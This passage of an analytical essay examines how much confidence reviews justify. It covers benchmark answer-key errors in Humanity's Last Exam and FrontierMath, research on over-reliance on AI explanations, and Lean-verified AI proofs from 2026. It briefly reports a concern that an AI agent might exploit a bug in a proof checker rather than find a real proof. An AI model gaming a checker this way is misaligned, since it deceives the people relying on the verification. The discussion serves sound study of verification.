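A reviewer can also spend the time gathering details that don't test anything. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students a real patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right on average.

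| | After the first instalment | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 26% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 53% |

By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 answers right and had 7. Reading more of the life story made the judges more confident, but perhaps the story did not contain the answers, in which case reading more could not have helped.

Paul Slovic and Bernard Corrigan found the same pattern in people who had chosen the information themselves. They asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict race results, to pick the most useful of the 88 items on a typical racing form. The handicappers then predicted the top finishers in 40 past races four times, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 of their chosen items. Slovic and Corrigan had removed anything that would identify the horses. The former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes the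 results in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). With more items, two handicappers became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. With five items, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

The handicapper study was tiny and never appeared as a journal article, so most people know it from retellings. Later work is consistent with it, though. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

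Detail can also impress readers who can't judge it. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one with an added sentence containing an equation that made no sense there. People with degrees in subjects such as the humanities and social sciences rated the research more highly with the equation, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

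Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

Detail is still useful when a reviewer can check a claim against it, as they can check the 31% figure against the cited trial report. The author's four-page appendix on the drug's history would make the reviewer feel better informed, but it would read the same whether the figure was right or wrong.

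### Explanations that readers can check

An AI system's explanations often don't help users notice its wrong answers, though many people hoped they would. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting the wrong answers over-reliance.

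*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. It reports five studies with 731 participants, most of whom had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and, in some conditions, highlighted a path to it. In an easy maze, the highlighted path made little difference, because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the suggestion. In a hard maze, following the path was much less work than searching, and over-reliance fell. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. People also over-relied on the system less when they could earn more money for a right answer.

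The highlighted path works because people can check the suggested exit by following it. If the exit is wrong, they will see the path go through a wall. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that, in general, an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI system could alone only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. If a model says that it classed a review as negative because of the word "disappointing", the reader learns what the model responded to but cannot tell from this whether the classification is correct.

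One objection is that expert work rarely has anything as clear as a maze's walls. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment closer to expert work, in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on its wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions and sources both give readers a way to catch errors. But a source helps only readers who open it or know enough to doubt it, and a longer list of references may impress everyone else.

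### How "reviewed" comes to mean "checked"

A reviewer can judge a text sensibly and still give others unearned confidence in it. Suppose a specialist skims the invented report for an hour, rightly concludes that it is about 72% likely to be sound, and writes "reviewed, no objections" on it. A board that sees only this note may well assume that someone went through the calculations. It can't tell from the note which items the specialist checked, or that the estimate was 72%.

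Mary Tate and Haibo Yang describe how this happens in organisations in their commentary *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, which draws on a panel of business people. An employee with an AI system can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on a subject the employee knows little about. The report then goes to an expert for a "sanity check", but the expert also has to correct its errors and give the final endorsement. Tate and Yang estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped. Some reviewers cope by letting things through.

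These are impressions rather than measurements. At 300 words a page, the report has 15,000 words and takes about an hour to read. At the invented report's rate of about 4 words a minute, checking it would take about 60 hours. An afternoon is only enough time for a sanity check, even if the organisation calls it something else.

Two AI benchmarks are well-documented examples. A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key, and when a developer reports a model's score, nearly everyone takes the key as correct. Experts reviewed both benchmarks, but later checks found far more errors in each than people had assumed.

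### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from specialists around the world, each with an answer and a short explanation of why it is right. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, expert reviewers gave about 13,000 questions one to three reviews each, and the organisers then approved the final selection.

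The instructions did not require reviewers to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. Ríos (2025) describes this as a limit of five minutes per rationale, but FutureHouse, which later audited the questions, reported it as an exemption, so reviewers were free to take longer. They could also skip the full check on hard questions, which the exam was designed to contain.

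The organisers had a practical reason for such a rule. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours. At 90 minutes each, the average time to grade one competition solution in the study by Pandit and colleagues, reviewing them would take 19,500 hours.

The selection method made wrong answer keys more common. The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If models miss 10% of the sound questions and 90% of the faulty ones, 95 sound questions and 45 faulty ones survive, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 32%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A faulty question is more likely than a sound one to pass this filter, so passing it should lower anyone's confidence in a question,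 and the expert reviewers had to make up for that.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own agent and independent experts. It reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. According to Ríos, the literature supported about 50% of the answers, and the verdict on about 20% depended on how one interprets the question.

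One question asked how long a single-dose ampule (a small sealed glass container) of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, citing an American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard as setting that limit for vials, not ampules, and an independent expert agreed that an ampule's contents must be used immediately. A reviewer who checked only that the standard exists would have approved the question. Finding the error requires locating the standard and reading the right passage, which takes about 10 minutes at the times assumed for the invented report's citations.

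FutureHouse had a reason to look for errors, since it had been testing its own agent on these questions. An answer that contradicts the literature is not always wrong, although The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* largely equated the two. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The makers had not claimed that their questions were free of errors, and Scale AI was already offering rewards for reports of serious ones before the audit. After it, Phan and colleagues ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and added the result to their paper. In that review, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Phan and colleagues consider this normal for expert-level benchmarks and point out that doctors often disagree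 about complex questions. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the counting rule. But a reader who took "expert-reviewed" to mean that nearly every answer was right would have been mistaken on either figure.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions using outside experts and AI models that attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decision.

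| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Could not be settled | 689 | 28% |

The team also corrected rationales and formatting, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Many of the unsettled questions were in engineering, the humanities and social science, where the checkers mostly could not tell whether a question was sound. One of the wrong answers was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often a model would accept the drafts if it played both roles. The answer key gave a rate below 1 on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one calculation to the next, but the theoretical rate is exactly 1.

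After Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of some questions, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. The team works at Alibaba, whose models were in the comparison, but rival models gained as much. A more serious concern is that AI models helped find and repair the errors, which may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give. Independent experts would have to recheck a sample of the revisions to rule this out.

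### FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of them secret. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI's review was more demanding than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Expert mathematicians verified each problem's correctness, looked for ambiguities and assessed its difficulty. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, and Epoch AI compared this with the error rate of other major benchmarks. It said it would expand the reviews and the rewards for reporting errors.

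More problems turned up. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded two faults in the most difficult part of the benchmark, one in the grading program and one in the wording of a problem. In May, Epoch AI said in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A full human review followed.

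The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Models ranked in much the same order on the new version but all scored higher, as one would expect if errors in the answer key had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

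The two error rates give a rough estimate of how much the second review helped. If 42 of every 100 problems were faulty and the second reviewers found 5 of them, they caught about 12% of the faulty problems. Of the 95 problems that passed, 58 were sound, or 61%. A pass should therefore have raised a reader's confidence that a problem was sound only from 58% to 61%, but a reader who took 1 in 20 as the true error rate would have been 95% confident. This estimate assumes that the sample resembled the rest and that the later audit was right about every error. Some of the 147 faults may also have been minor enough for a second reviewer to let them pass.

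The catch rate is probably low because confirming an answer to such a problem takes nearly as much work as solving it. Following a five-page solution and finding it convincing is much quicker, and a mathematician can honestly call that verifying it.

Epoch deserves credit for running the audit, publishing the result and keeping the old version available. Its method also resembled the one Leike recommends, in which AI systems point out possible errors and people judge them. Any errors that both the AI systems and the people missed are still there.

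### What a short review is good for

A short review catches obvious faults. Someone who read the invented report once would probably notice an impossible percentage or a missing section, and a glance at the references would reveal a placeholder name.

A fail is also more informative than a pass. In the manager's office, 35 sound reports and 45 flawed ones fail, so a failed report has a 44% chance of being sound. A pass raises the chance that a report is sound by 2 percentage points, and a fail lowers it by 26. This makes the review useful for deciding which reports to check in full. Fully checking the 80 failed reports would uncover 45 flawed ones, compared with about 24 in a random sample of 80. This would still miss the 255 flawed reports that passed.

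Expecting a review can also make an author more careful. An author who knows that somebody will open ten of the citations has a reason to get all 80 right. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied over 600 village road projects in Indonesia and told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, instead of the usual 4% chance. In those villages, the gap between what officials claimed to have spent and engineers' estimates of the cost was 8 percentage points smaller. A quick read-through would presumably deter less than these audits did.

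Deterrence raises the share of sound texts before anyone reviews them. If the prospect of a review cut the share of flawed reports from 30% to 20%, a reader should be 80% confident that a report is sound before its review, and 82% confident after it passes. A reader who trusts reviewed texts more than a pass alone justifies may therefore be partly right. Deterrence works only when authors could do better by trying harder, and it doesn't prevent mistakes they can't see.

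### When a short review does add information

A short review is most informative when bad texts have many faults that a reviewer can find quickly. Suppose careful authors misstate 2% of their sources and careless ones 30%. A reviewer picks ten of a report's 80 citations at random, reads the relevant passages in 100 minutes, and finds that all ten are right. This would happen 82% of the time with a careful author and 3% of the time with a careless one, a likelihood ratio of about 29. A reviewer who was 70% sure that the author was careful can now be nearly 99% sure. If the argument had a single fatal flaw, checking ten steps of reasoning in the same 100 minutes would have a 17% chance of reaching it. The citation check is strong evidence about how the author handles sources but weaker evidence about the argument, because a careful author can still reason badly.

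The order in which a reviewer works also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least. A reviewer can do the same with a calculation by estimating the answer before looking at the author's. Looking for reasons against the text also helps. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and then write down a reason for or against their answer. Their confidence moved closer to their accuracy only when they wrote a reason against it.

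Other people can use a review only if they know what it covered. Instead of "reviewed", a reviewer can write a note one line longer, such as "Opened 10 of the 80 citations, chosen at random, and all 10 were accurate; did not check the calculations". The board then knows what remains untested, and the next reviewer can start with the calculations.

An office can also measure its reviews by planting errors. If it adds ten reports, each with a serious planted error, to a year's work and nine of them pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most about 1.1. Ten reports are too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that a pass from that office does not justify 95% confidence.

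## Proofs checked by a computer and not read by a person

A reviewer with five hours for a 40-hour check has to leave most of the items unchecked. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing an argument as a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, however long the proof is, without anyone having to read it. Writing formal proofs used to be so laborious that few people did it. In the second half of 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of famous results that run to millions of lines.

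### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Taylor uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

A theorem in Lean needs definitions, a statement and a proof. In a small example from Lean's creator, de Moura, the definition is that a number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. The statement is that if *n* is odd, so is *n* × *n*. To prove it, the author has to supply a whole number that, when doubled and increased by 1, gives *n* × *n*. Multiplying out (2*k* + 1) × (2*k* + 1) gives 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so the number is 2*k*² + 2*k*.

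Authors usually give Lean short commands, which it expands into a proof with every logical step written out. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the author had given 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs. This design suits AI-written mathematics because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how.

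The usual reply to the objection that using one program to check another is circular is that a language model is statistical, while a kernel applies exact rules (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Kernels have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though he has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement.

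### What a person still has to read

A proof assistant's kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions to confirm that they mean what the author claims.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. His two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

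A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed 0 would be false, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author excluded 0 but added the condition that *a* + *b* = *c*, the statement would be true and a student could prove it in a few lines. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it doesn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

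A short statement can depend on long definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 4 minutes a line, the University of Maryland's rate for inspecting software, checking them would take about 370 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a misstated version would probably be false.

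A reader also has to know what the proof assumes. An author can declare any claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or use the keyword "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this check is quick. Most of Mathlib relies on three standard axioms.

### The labour of formalising a page

The mathematicians Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, had no formal proof until 2005. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years.

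*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) applies the 2005 estimate of 40 hours per textbook page to a 166-page paper by OpenAI. Cook assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, which gives 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 work-years, whereas OpenAI's model took 17 hours.

The factor of 20 is a guess. The 132,800 hours are also labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the model may have worked at once. A fair comparison would use costs, but OpenAI has not published the cost of this step. Even so, these problems are not enough to explain a gap of nearly 8,000 times.

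Buzzard had been leading an effort to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, on a five-year grant. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalised it in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic (2026) reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines. That is about 2,100 lines per page.

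### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The prize rules allow an outside force. In the proof, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. The hard part is making the largest terms in the equations cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remains.

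OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It gave AI agents different versions of each problem. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents solved a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a separate OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours on the Lean version of the proof.

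NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that few mathematicians doubted the result, because the Lean code compiled. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also attributed mathematicians' confidence on the day of the announcement to the Lean check.

They had much more trouble with the 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he expects it to be useful after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof and was in a dispute with OpenAI, called the paper terribly written, but also admitted that his own rushed paper was not very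 well written.

The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof spent years reconstructing its reasoning and still could not certify it. With Navier–Stokes, mathematicians accepted the conclusion within days but then spent weeks trying to follow the argument.

OpenAI said it did not plan to claim the prize. The Clay institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would deliberately take its time with the review, according to Hindustan Times. On the same day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group on how to review and release results, but gave it no say over the pace of its research.

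### When the formal proof and the paper differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares passages of the 166-page paper with the Lean code to test whether the Lean check covers the written proof. It begins with a schoolbook theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. (At *x* = 0, the expression is 1 but this factorisation gives −1.) ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

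This happens because the model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

They then describe two mismatches in OpenAI's work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper limits the size of a solution and its derivatives (its rates of change) using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. The second mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The three authors used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies but found checking them by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

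They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The computer has checked only one of the two proofs, so the one in the paper could still contain an error. The mismatches are weak evidence of one, since people who formalise proofs by hand also change the details, as the Kepler team did. Needing a fifth derivative may also be harmless when the functions have derivatives of every order. But the Lean code does not check Lemma 8.6 as printed, so a mathematician who wants to use it in that form has to check it.

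Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that this is harder in general than deciding whether any given program will stop. Like Turing's result, this concerns a method that would have to work for every possible text, so it does not show that two experts would struggle to translate one particular paper.

Sometimes the gap between the code and the paper is much wider. In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, and Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" can still wrongly conclude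 that a computer has checked its main theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann showed that the zeros of a certain function (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros.

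Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Claude. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him explaining that it would be inappropriate to post an "unreadable travesty" of a paper. In a footnote, he said he had tried to write one anyway and reached more than 250,000 pages.

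Many news reports repeated that number as the length of an unreleased written proof. Alpöge then said on X that it had been a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also wrote that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it may be unnecessary.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirm four things:

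1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had reported.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers accept the proof.

People had to check the first point by reading, but they had little to read. The statement had been part of Mathlib before Alpöge's announcement, and experts had vetted it. It says that if Riemann's function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is one half. It excludes 1 because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, even where Riemann's function has none.

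Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and published the results on the day of the announcement.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Run the independent checker nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche, Breitner's checker | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Match |

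The two fastest runs in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used 64 or more processor threads. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read the code once. In the invented expert report, checking takes 57 times as long as reading, but a computer can finish checking this proof before a person has read 200 lines at one line a second.

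Passing a computer check is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than passing human review. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That overlooks the possibility that the theorem was stated incorrectly in the formal proof, but so many people have used Mathlib's definitions that an undetected mistake there is unlikely. Nobody has measured how often such checks pass false theorems.

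The code does not make the argument easy to understand, and even its author, Alpöge, admits that he does not yet understand all of it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks and, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports, posted a draft explanation of the methods. On 22 November, the Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

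Mathematicians are also working through a rival proof, a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. Mathematicians can follow the proof as they check it, but they have no quick way to tell whether it is right.

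### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known forces of nature. Physicists trust its predictions, but nobody had shown that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Showing that it does is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence part, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. It gave the material to five physicists, led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The model had written the proof by 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the company's announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes. Formalising took more than five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes.

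The committee concentrated on the statement. In a 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 10 November, they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they released about a million lines of Lean but withheld the 1,147 pages, which they did not claim to understand fully.

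On 25 November, after much criticism, Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had, marked as unassessed. They also revealed that the formal theorem OpenAI had first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They had also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They thought this experience justified a short delay before release, but agreed that physicists as a whole should decide such policies.

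Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disagrees about both the delay and the result. He argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy let OpenAI's claims stand while no outsider could challenge them. His main objection to the result, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence" arguments, which show that some limiting theory exists without establishing what it is like. Woit thinks OpenAI proved existence only in this sense.

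The committee's judgement deserves some weight, especially because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description. But no proof checker can settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the theorem is the right one. Anyone checking the Riemann proof has a short, familiar statement to read, whereas five specialists needed about two weeks to satisfy themselves about the Yang–Mills statement, and an informed critic still disagrees with them.

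### Whether an unread proof is enough

Philosophers and computer scientists had a similar argument in 1979. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours, using a computer to work through far more cases than anyone could check by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and verify it. He compared trusting a computer to accepting results on the word of a genius called Simon, although he thought there were better reasons to trust a computer. Those reasons are evidence about machines and programs, so the theorem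 rests partly on experience, as results in physics do.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, so surveyability is not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that long hand calculations also depend on evidence that the person doing them is reliable, much as Hume had said of accountants. If they are right, an unread formal proof differs from an ordinary one in how strong the evidence for it is, and for a long proof a computer check usually gives stronger evidence.

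Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding errors along the way. They thought nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that computers produce to show that a program is correct. A programmer who received thousands of lines of output and the word "VERIFIED" would therefore have little reason for confidence.

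James Fetzer replied in *Program Verification* (1988) that a proof can be valid whether or not a community accepts it. De Millo and his co-authors were right that nobody would read such proofs, but they underestimated how much a small, well-tested checker can establish without readers. The Riemann proof did go through a social process, a day in which people compiled the code, compared the statement and ran competing checkers. This did not produce the other things De Millo and his co-authors valued, such as simpler versions of the argument and ideas that others can reuse.

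Today's critics mostly object to the missing explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions to the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that mathematics is about why something is true, and that this proof doesn't explain why. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thinks Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

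Others are more positive. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Maynard, who had complained about the Navier–Stokes paper, thinks the Riemann proof could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it. Terence Tao expects understanding it to take time but notes that people can at least consult its human author.

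These mathematicians mostly agree about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they disagree about whether establishing its truth is enough to count as a contribution. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and an unread proof is enough for those because only the conclusion matters, but someone who hopes to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand the proof. Taylor uses AI to formalise his own papers, so he both understands the argument and has a computer check it.

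### Why this does not work for most expert prose

A formal proof needs an unambiguous statement. "The drug is suitable for patients over 75" is ambiguous until someone defines "suitable", and doctors may reasonably disagree on the definition. Checkers would then spend most of their effort on the definitions, as happened with Yang–Mills.

Expert reports also depend on facts about the world. Someone formalising the drug report's argument might enter "the trial cut admissions by 31%" as an assumption. Lean could confirm that the predicted savings follow from it, but the check would still pass if the trial had found 13%. They would also have to enter any unproved warrants as assumptions.

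Formalising could still help, because Lean can list the assumptions behind a conclusion. The list would show a reviewer what to check by other means, much as Ma's blueprints would. Formalising is most useful when people have already written the rules down exactly. Researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, and Cook suggests using it for security policies and financial contracts.

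Far less of the invented expert report can be formalised. Fifteen of its 20 calculations use printed numbers, so they are the easiest to put into Lean. Checking them by hand takes two and a half of the 40 total hours, or about 6%. Somebody would also have to confirm that each formal calculation matches the sentence in the report, and checking the 80 citations would still take 20 hours.
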